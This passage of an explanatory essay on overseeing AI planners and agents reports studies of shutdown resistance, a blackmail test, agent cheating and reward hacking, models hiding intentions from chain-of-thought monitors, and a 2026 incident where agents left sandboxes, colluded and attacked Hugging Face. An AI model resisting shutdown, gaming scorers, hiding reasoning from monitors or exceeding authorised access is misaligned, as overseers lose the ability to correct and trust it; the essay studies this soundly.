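People can correct a planner only if they notice that something is wrong with it, preferably before an accident. A planner gives them more to inspect than a learned policy does, because its program can save each step of the decision. That record is more useful if people can read more of it, and less useful if some of the planning happens where the program can't record it.

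### What the log of a search contains

When the hospital robot goes around the visitor, its program can save the cost function, every plan it scored, the predicted states and the value of each cost term. An engineer can see from this log that the robot chose the route by the wall because it had the lowest total cost, 28, and rejected driving straight ahead because it predicted a collision. The engineer can also rerun the decision with a different cost. Driving straight ahead takes 20 seconds, so the robot would have brushed against the visitor only if a collision had cost less than 8. The actual cost was 1,000, far above that threshold.

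With a learned policy, engineers see only the resulting movement. They can test the network on thousands of other images, but they have to guess what it responds to because it has no collision penalty they can vary.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about LeCun's 2022 design, argues that explicit planning makes a system much easier to interpret. Every action has a clear cause, since the planner predicted it would lead to a low-cost state. A separate program could also search the chosen plan for catastrophic states before the system carries it out. The post concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model such checks and avoid them.

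| What an overseer wants to know | Factory controller | LeCun's planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | A formula that engineers wrote | A formula plus a critic network's forecast | Nowhere that engineers can point to |
| The options it compared | In the log | In the log | No record |
| The predicted outcomes | Temperatures and pressures | Lists of learned numbers | No record |
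| Why this action won | It had the lowest total | It had the lowest total, which includes the critic's forecast | Engineers have to infer it from tests |

### Learned states and a learned critic

In LeCun's design, each predicted state is a list of numbers, and nothing in training makes any particular number stand for a visitor. One commenter on the forum post called the design "still a big old pile of vectors", no easier to read than any other network. Another thought it looked extraordinarily hard to interpret, though other approaches would be worse. An overseer would also have a lot to read, because a search like those Tian and colleagues ran, with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, scores 9,000 plans for a single decision.

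Engineers can translate part of the log with a probe, a small network that extracts one fact from another network's internal numbers. For the robot, people would label several thousand images by whether a visitor is within a metre, and train the probe to recover the label from the encoded state. A program could then apply the probe to every predicted state. But the probe detects only what people labelled. It is also trained on encoded real images, so it may misclassify the unusual predicted states that a strong search tends to find.

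Engineers could instead train a network to turn each state back into a picture. Because LeCun's representations drop details that the model cannot predict, this network would have to invent them. It might draw an intact vase because most vases are intact.

The critic, which forecasts the penalties that arise after a plan ends, is another part that an overseer can't read. Suppose the robot gets one penalty point for every second until delivery and plans ten seconds ahead. The route by the wall adds 10 points within the plan, and the critic forecasts another 18, for a total of 28. Waiting also adds 10, but the critic forecasts another 80, for a total of 90. The next day, with a different visitor in the corridor, the critic forecasts only 15 for waiting, which lowers its total to 25, so the robot waits. The log shows that the critic's forecast determined the choice, but not why the forecast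 fell from 80 to 15. The critic may have learned that people with trolleys soon move on, or it may be wrong.

Engineers can test such forecasts without understanding them. The memory in LeCun's design stores each state with its cost, so engineers can compare the forecast of 15 with what happened next. If the robot stood in the corridor for 80 seconds, the critic's forecast was wrong. But engineers can make this check only after the event, and it covers only the harms that the intrinsic cost measures.

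Dividing the system into modules helps an overseer only if each module does what its name suggests. LeCun made all the modules in the 2022 design differentiable so that the gradient of the cost can flow back through the world model for both learning and planning. If engineers used that gradient to adjust the world model's weights, they would be training it to predict low-cost futures instead of accurate ones. The model could lower the cost just by forecasting fewer collisions. The forum post raises a related concern, that a world model trained jointly with the other modules might learn a policy of its own. Assran and colleagues avoided the problem in V-JEPA 2 by training the world model only to predict, without rewards. LeCun later said that the objective plays no part in learning, which would also rule out the problem.

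### Compiling a planner into a policy

Planning is slow, and LeCun's 2022 paper gives a further reason to avoid it where possible. The system has only one world model, so it can plan for only one complex task at a time. He therefore proposes to "compile" skills into policies, a form of amortization. The planner first works out good action sequences. A policy network then receives each state along the way, and training adjusts its weights to

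```
minimize   the sum over t of   D( a*_t , A(s_t) )
```

a*_t is the action the planner chose at step t, A(s_t) is the action the policy gives for the same state, and D measures the difference between them. Afterwards, several such policies can run at once. LeCun compares the policy to the fast, automatic thinking that psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "System 1", and the planner to the deliberate thinking he calls "System 2".

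The policy chooses its action without using the world model or the cost module, so an overseer has no predicted outcomes or rejected plans to inspect. No guardrail cost applies to that action either, although the policy has learned to act as if one did in situations like those in its training. A new guardrail cost has no effect until somebody retrains the policy.

Two ideas in LeCun's paper could limit the loss. The system can use the policy's answer as the starting point for a search, which saves time while the costs still determine the action. It can also run the world model for one step alongside the policy. LeCun suggests this as a way to improve the world model, but engineers could use the same prediction to check the action against the guardrails before the robot moves. A one-step check would miss a danger that takes longer to develop.

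### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Removing explicit search does not necessarily remove planning. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a tree search. They switched off the search to find out whether the policy network alone calculates future moves or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. This network has 109 million parameters, learned to match the results of an earlier model's searches, and plays at a rating of over 2600 on Lichess.

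The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept the roughly 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to require thinking ahead. They ran three kinds of test on these puzzles.

- **Replacing internal numbers.** The network stores separate numbers for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this in a middle layer to the square where the player's *next* move would land, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, it was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.
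- **Cutting one connection.** One number out of about 1.5 million controls how much information passes from the square of that later move to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%.
- **Probing.** A simple probe found the square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not working out the answer by itself.

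Together these tests are strong evidence that the network looks ahead, because the first two show that information about the later move affects its choice. However, the researchers deliberately picked difficult positions and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks varies greatly with the position.

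*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; revised November 2026) shows that finding such a mechanism is not enough to predict behaviour. The researchers worked out which move the same network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the network would have played the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, but the last layers replaced that move. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

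The look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles, where a probe could still read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved ones. But 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for cautious play. After they shifted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

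An overseer who had found the look-ahead and read the planned move from it would have predicted the wrong move in these positions. An explicit planner carries out the plan with the lowest total, so nothing can change the result between the log and the action.

The same experiment shows what amortization can lose. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles. On average it devoted 93.1% of its effort to the correct move, so the process the network had learned to imitate would have found the answer. The researchers chose these puzzles because the network fails on them, and the network solved 88.6% of a more general set of 10,000. But they think positions like the forgotten puzzles probably never came up in training. A policy is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a new search would help most.

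LeCun's system would have to recognise those situations and switch back to planning. The policy produces an action whether or not the situation is familiar, so another component has to decide when to switch. The obvious candidate is the configurator, which sets up the other modules for each task, but the forum post points out that LeCun's paper barely specifies how it works.

### Planning without a search to copy

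Leela's network learned from the results of searches, so when it looks ahead it might only be imitating them. Studies of the puzzle game Sokoban avoid this problem. The player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learns the game by reinforcement learning, with no world model and no search program. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one step to the next. When researchers gave it extra time to compute by showing it the first image ten times before letting it move, its solve rate rose by 4.7%.

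*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network represents whole sequences of future actions and that these plans influence what it does. Its planning also works on levels larger than the architecture was built to handle. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), many of the network's channels (separate grids of internal numbers) directly encode its tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. So a network rewarded only for good results can learn to plan, even though its designers wrote no search procedure and no program logs its plans.

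### The worry about inner optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of inner optimizers, which it calls mesa-optimizers. These are networks that have learned to search for whatever best meets some internal objective. Training might favour such a network because a single search procedure can handle many situations that would otherwise each need a separate rule.

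Training rewards a network's behaviour, and several internal objectives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a hospital trains a network to deliver medicines to the nurses' desk in a building where the charger always stands beside that desk. A network that searches for routes to the charger would score as well as one that searches for routes to the desk. If staff later move the charger to the basement, the first network takes the medicines to the basement, and if somebody closes a door on the way, it finds another route. A network that had learned only to turn left at the lift would fail more clumsily and be easier to stop.

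Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about an inner optimizer that understands its own training. It could behave as its trainers want so that they don't change its objective, then pursue that objective once it judges that training is over. Tests of its behaviour would not expose it, so overseers would have to find the objective inside the network.

The experiments so far support only parts of this account, and the evidence for each part comes from different networks. The chess and Sokoban networks contain plans that affect their moves, but researchers have not found an internal objective in either that conflicts with the training objective. The video game agent that ran past its coin had learned the wrong target, but nobody showed that it was searching. Jenner and colleagues suggest using Leela and similar networks to study the risk on a small scale.

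An explicit planner does not rule out hidden optimization, since its world model and critic are also trained networks. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about how serious this is. One argued that there is less pressure on training to create an optimizer when the system already contains one. Another replied that any module might do its job better by optimizing. A third was moderately optimistic that engineers can tailor each module narrowly enough for a world model to remain only a world model. The V-JEPA 2 approach of training purely on prediction fits that suggestion, but it doesn't guarantee that no search develops inside the predictor. The same uncertainty applies to Bengio's Predictor, which is also a network trained to predict.

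### Written reasoning as a partly visible search

LeCun's remark to Manyika that "there's no search in a pure LLM" is correct about the program around a large language model. It doesn't show that the model itself never searches, because the Sokoban network plans without a search program around it. Jenner and colleagues caution that their chess results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models either.

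The reasoning models of 2026 fit LeCun's description poorly. A model working on a program may write that a loop would be simplest, then write that the loop fails on an empty list, and try something else. The text contains an option, a predicted outcome and a reason for rejecting the option, much like an entry in a planner's log. Sandmann and colleagues compare the training of these models with Leela's. The model guides a search through possible chains of reasoning, and reinforcement learning trains the successful chains into its weights. On this view, training a reasoning model is also a kind of amortization, but part of the search remains written out.

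That text is useful to an overseer. In the 2025 study *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one language model read the chain of thought that another produced while working on programming tasks. The monitor looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the actions and outputs, and GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model.

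A planner chooses using the numbers in its log, whereas a language model's written reasoning is an output, and the model may reach its answer in some other way. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes tests in which researchers gave models a hint to the answer. The models often used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Training can also change what the model writes. OpenAI's researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward. A little optimization made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with more, they learned to hide their intentions and kept exploiting the tests.

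Google produced a similar result by accident in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives details, which are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

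| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the model was behaving much better, when it was probably behaving worse. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones would have increased from about 11 to 46.

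Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. That model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the other model stopped. One small pair of runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model, but it was in the same direction as in OpenAI's experiment. Google cites the accident as a reason for not penalizing its models' reasoning.

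Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the task is worth 10, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. Breaking the rule then adds 4 to the expected reward. If the monitor catches one violation in five and the penalty is 15, the expected penalty is 3, so training favours the violation. If the agent then learns to halve its chance of being caught, the expected penalty falls to 1.5.

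Baum argues that the same incentives favour motivated reasoning even when the reward never grades the reasoning. When reasoning that a rule does not apply leads to a rewarded violation, the reward also strengthens that reasoning. The overseer would then read a sincere-looking argument for breaking the rule. This is an analysis of incentives, and the strength of the effect in practice depends on the monitor and the penalty.

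Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability that did not exist when Google released the model. The more control a model has, the weaker its written reasoning is as evidence of how it reached its answer.

Some reasoning may stop appearing as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. In machine-learning research, the term refers to passing internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing a word. The Sokoban network improved in much the same way when researchers gave it extra steps before its first move, and they had to use probes to find its plans.

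## What the behaviour of today's AI agents shows

Most AI agents in use in 2026 are language models that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task and writes a command, then the program carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Developers first train the model to imitate human writing, then reward it for results, such as code that passes a test. No program scores each option's predicted outcome against an objective that designers wrote, so these agents are neither LeCun's planner nor Bengio's Predictor. Both men have explained why such agents misbehave, and recent experiments and accidents are relevant to their explanations.

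LeCun blames this year's incidents on leaky sandboxes, and told Forlini that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. He thinks the agents did as people asked, though he also calls language models unsafe because they have no objectives and only emulate people. Bengio blames implicit agency, which he traces to imitation and to rewards for outcomes. The two explanations differ most over an agent that knows its instructions forbid something useful. Clear instructions should stop such an agent if LeCun is right that the agents did as people asked, but some agents will go ahead anyway if Bengio is right.

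### Experiments on shutdown

In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that their next request for a problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

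Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The result therefore fits both LeCun's explanation and the coffee calculation, in which the robot avoids shutdown only to deliver the coffee.

The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. The rate fell to 2% only when they said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

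A team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions could remove the remaining resistance to shutdown in three leading models. The resistance disappeared when the team explained how to shut down, and also when it gave the reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace the model. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when given that reason. This suggests that the resistance came mostly from confusion over conflicting instructions or a strong tendency to finish tasks.

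Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which no model could do significant harm, and that most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models. The last point is true only when the models were instructed to comply, since three models resisted at high rates without that instruction.

In another experiment that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had told it to blackmail anyone, but LeCun's remark about emulation could explain why it did. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. Bengio also expects imitation to have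 this effect, so the experiment does not support either man's view over the other's. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If so, developers can train away at least some of the behaviour a model picks up by imitation.

Anthropic has since published similar tests in which models acted against a user's instructions for reasons other than self-preservation. They did so to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague.

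### How often agents cheat

Cheating is much more common than blackmail, and researchers can measure it on ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent cheats if it interferes with the program that scores it, follows the literal wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, or oversteps a limit on what it may do. The table shows seven of the 20 models. Some of the figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

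| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All seven are language models, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. All seven also lack an explicit objective, so that can't explain the differences. This weakens LeCun's claim that language models are intrinsically unsafe, though it doesn't refute it. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated as often in ordinary use as in the test, a company that gave it a million tasks a day would see 8,000 cases of cheating each day.

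In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The request did not mention the other team, so this is a small example of an incomplete objective. A planner that minimised only occupied space would have deleted the file too.

Other experiments test whether agents cheat when told not to. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked each of the 1,518 runs. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

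LeCun's explanation could account for most of that drop, since the models behaved much better once people asked for what they wanted, but it can't account for the cheating that remained. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning than without one. The kind of cheating also changed, from looking up solutions online to probing the test system, much as the coffee robot took a detour when its designers penalized disabling the switch.

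Agents also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and the work had been accepted, 94% cheated. Even when they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated.

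This copying happens while the agents work, not in training, but it supports the view that language models tend to copy what others do in the text they are given. The effect lasted when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. But imitation of teammates cannot explain the 33% that cheated with nothing to copy.

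### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work in closed sandboxes, but they reached the internet and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never released.

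METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that from 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

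Much of OpenAI's account supports LeCun's complaint about containment. The company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its products have, and did not use its existing monitors for the models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software could reduce their tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. These figures are OpenAI's own, because its agreement with the investigators excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked.

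But the agents did not do "exactly what they've been asked to do", as LeCun claimed they did. Their task was to attack specified test programs, and OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with it. Some agents recognised this. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope", then reasoned that the attack could still help reach the goal. Better sandboxes might have contained the agents but would not have changed what they were trying to do.

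The agents probably behaved this way because of their training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training rewarded it. The models had also learned to keep trying. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Bengio's account predicts this kind of behaviour, because a system trained on outcomes has little reason to stop at an honest failure. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

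Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They kept working because they believed the scorer also checked how they had found the answers. It did not, so days of further work could not improve their scores. An agent that merely emulated the people in its training text might also attack a computer, but this persistence looks more like an attempt to get a passing grade.

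The evidence does not point to a desire for survival. Agents recruited others as "sacrificial" members, which deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer.

The agents' goals also differed, and some changed during the incident. Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and left. Others stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. One agent paused because its task did not cover unauthorised action against Hugging Face. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Here a goal passed from one agent to another through text, which fits the copying in Vaid's experiments and LeCun's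 description of models as imitators. It is also consistent with Bengio's view, since imitation is one of his two sources of implicit agency. The goals in this incident directed days of work, but they changed easily with what the agents read.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's agents also attacked outside systems during tests, and the evidence for bad containment is stronger in those cases. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude was told in its test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. An agent that follows instructions to attack a website it believes is simulated is doing what people asked. The same outside partner built the tests for all four models.

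The company's later cases are harder to explain this way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, reached data behind an access restriction, and got around limits on its browsing tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than its earlier incidents.

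In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, just as the agents with unsolved tasks kept trying. This only moderately favours Bengio's explanation, because Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations involved. A model could also work around a restriction because it failed to recognise that the restriction was meant for it.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That works for a test, but not for an assistant that must use real websites to book appointments or file forms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more selective safeguard. A classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a safety filter outside a planner, this safeguard depends on recognising a harmful action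 in time.

Published rates of cheating by AI agents may be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to detect cheating in its tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because that model may miss cases. None of the tests specifically prompted a model to cheat.

### Why these agents do not test a planner

A model can ignore an instruction in its prompt, so such an instruction is not a guardrail cost. At Hugging Face, agents noted in their reasoning that an action was probably unauthorised, then took it. LeCun's planner would discard such a plan if its world model predicted unauthorised access and a hard constraint forbade it. This difference is the best argument for his design that the incidents provide.

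A penalty, unlike a constraint, would prevent a break-in only if it were large enough. Suppose failing a task costs 100, the task has no honest solution, and the planner predicts that a break-in has a 20% chance of success. The break-in lowers the expected task cost to 80, so a penalty below 20 would not prevent it. A hard constraint would leave only plans that fail the task, so the planner would choose one of those. OpenAI is now trying to train similar behaviour into its models by rewarding them for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

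Either kind of guardrail would also need a way to determine whether an action is authorised. One agent wrongly treated another agent's go-ahead as authorisation, and a learned guardrail cost could make the same mistake. Designers could avoid this error with a fixed list of permitted systems, but a well-built ordinary sandbox can enforce such a list too.

The incidents are also a poor test of Bengio's Predictor. OpenAI's agents had learned from rewards for outcomes, which Bengio wants to exclude from the Predictor's training. Their behaviour supports the concern about such rewards, but it cannot show that a system trained without them would have no goals. The planners that LeCun's colleagues have tested had no way to reach another company's servers.

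## Whether probabilistic inference counts as pursuing a goal

Bengio's Predictor has an objective during training, so it is consistent with LeCun's claim that no system can be useful without one. The safety question is whether estimating probabilities also gives a system a reason to change the world, as planning can. For example, a planner assigned to deliver coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off. Estimating and planning use almost the same mathematics, and some neuroscientists treat them as a single process.

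### Finding a belief by search

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and dark clouds appear on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of rain on a morning with dark clouds is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. This is the posterior, which combines the prior belief of 30% with the evidence of the clouds.

A program can also find the posterior by search. It tries different probabilities q and keeps the one that minimizes

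```
KL(q, prior)  +  average under q of [ −log P(clouds | weather) ]
```

The first term is the KL divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. The second measures how badly q explains the clouds. The sum equals the divergence between q and the posterior, plus a constant, so it is smallest when q is the posterior. The sum is 0.23 above its minimum for an answer of 30%, 0.04 above it for 50%, and at the minimum for 63%. Researchers use this kind of search, called variational inference, when there are too many possibilities to apply Bayes' rule directly.

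Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor's training objective to work in a similar way, as a measure of divergence from the posterior.

### Finding a plan by inference

Planning fits the same formula if a cost replaces the term for the evidence:

```
KL(q, prior)  +  average under q of [ cost(plan) / temperature ]
```

Here q assigns a probability to each plan, and the prior treats all plans as equally likely. At the minimum, q gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−cost/temperature). For plans with costs of 1, 2 and 5 at a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.007, which add up to 0.510. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

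| Temperature | Plan with cost 1 | Plan with cost 2 | Plan with cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |

As the temperature falls, the program picks the lowest-cost plan almost every time, which is what LeCun's planner does.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains why this counts as inference. It adds to the model an imaginary yes-or-no variable that marks a step as "optimal" with probability exp(reward), or exp(−cost). The variable is like a light that comes on with probability 0.37 if the robot follows the first plan, 0.14 for the second and 0.007 for the third. The program assumes that the light came on and uses Bayes' rule to infer which plan the robot followed. In a plan with several steps, the light has to come on at every step,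 so the costs add up. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents this approach as a continuation of Todorov's 2009 work on optimal control.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of the brain, based on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which perception, learning and action all minimize a quantity called free energy. The formula for the rain is a simple example of free energy. Suppose an animal's internal model predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees, but its senses report 35. The animal can reduce the mismatch, and with it the free energy, either by revising the prediction or by acting, for example by moving into the sun.

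The theory still needs preferences from somewhere. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, point out that "value-free" inference about states and actions does not by itself lead to adaptive behaviour. Levine's method adds the preference as an extra variable and leaves the model of the world accurate. Active inference instead biases the model, so that it predicts the preferred observations. The agent then picks the plan that minimizes

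```
G(plan)  =  − average of log P*(observation)  −  expected information gain
```

P* is the biased probability, which is high for observations the agent prefers. The second term favours plans from which the agent would learn something, so the agent explores deliberately, whereas Levine's method produces only random exploration.

Suppose engineers built the coffee robot this way, with a P* of 0.99 for coffee on the desk and 0.01 for no coffee. If it leaves its off switch alone, the coffee arrives 95% of the time, and G is 0.24. If it disables the switch, the coffee always arrives, and G is 0.01. This ignores the effort of disabling the switch and assumes that the robot would learn equally little from either plan. The robot therefore disables the switch, as the ordinary planner did.

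*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that active inference needs no explicit reward function. Engineers don't have to write one into the program, but the preferred observations serve the same purpose. Such a design may be harder to audit than LeCun's, because the preference is among the model's predictions. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the resulting model as a blend of accurate perception and reward.

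Bengio's design faces this danger too, since a biased prior could make the Predictor's posterior favour some outcome. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could engineer the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm. When they argue that the design is safe, they assume that nobody has done so and that the prior and the data serve only to establish what is true.

### Changing the belief or changing the world

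A thermometer and a thermostat can both reduce the squared difference between two temperatures. Suppose the room is at 17 degrees, the thermometer reads 20 and the thermostat is set to 20, so the squared difference is 9 for both. The thermometer brings it to zero when its reading falls to 17, and the thermostat does so by heating the room to 20. The formula (20 − 17)² does not show which of the two numbers will change.

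The two searches in the earlier formulas differ in the same way. In the rain example, the clouds really appeared, and the program adjusts its belief to fit them. In the planning example, the engineers invented the observation that a light came on to represent the result they want, and the robot acts to bring that result about. Without the invented observation, the same calculation would only describe what the robot is likely to do.

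Planning as inference also goes wrong if the program doesn't separate its beliefs from its choices. Suppose one route always carries a penalty of 1. Another carries no penalty if the floor is dry and a penalty of 20 if it is wet, and the floor is wet half the time. The second route's average penalty is 10, so a sensible planner avoids it. But if the program assumes success and applies Bayes' rule at a temperature of 1, the second route gets a weight of 0.50 and the first only 0.37. The program takes the dangerous route 58% of the time, because assuming success also leads it to infer that the floor was dry.

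Levine describes this as an agent that assumes it has some control over how the world responds. He corrects it by holding the world model's predictions fixed and letting the inference change only the actions. The program then takes the safe route 99.99% of the time. So planning can be written as inference, but a good planner needs beliefs that its preferences don't affect, as in LeCun's design.

### Formal tests for agents and goals

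The difference is less clear when a prediction affects events. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, most customers leave their money in the bank, and it fails 5% of the time. If it publishes 99%, customers rush to withdraw, and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both probabilities are correct, but the average squared error is 0.048 for the first and 0.010 for the second. Developers who selected the forecaster with the smallest error after publication would therefore favor one that publishes 99%, which makes the bank much more likely to fail.

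Researchers have proposed several definitions that can be applied to this forecaster, an ordinary weather forecaster and LeCun's planner.

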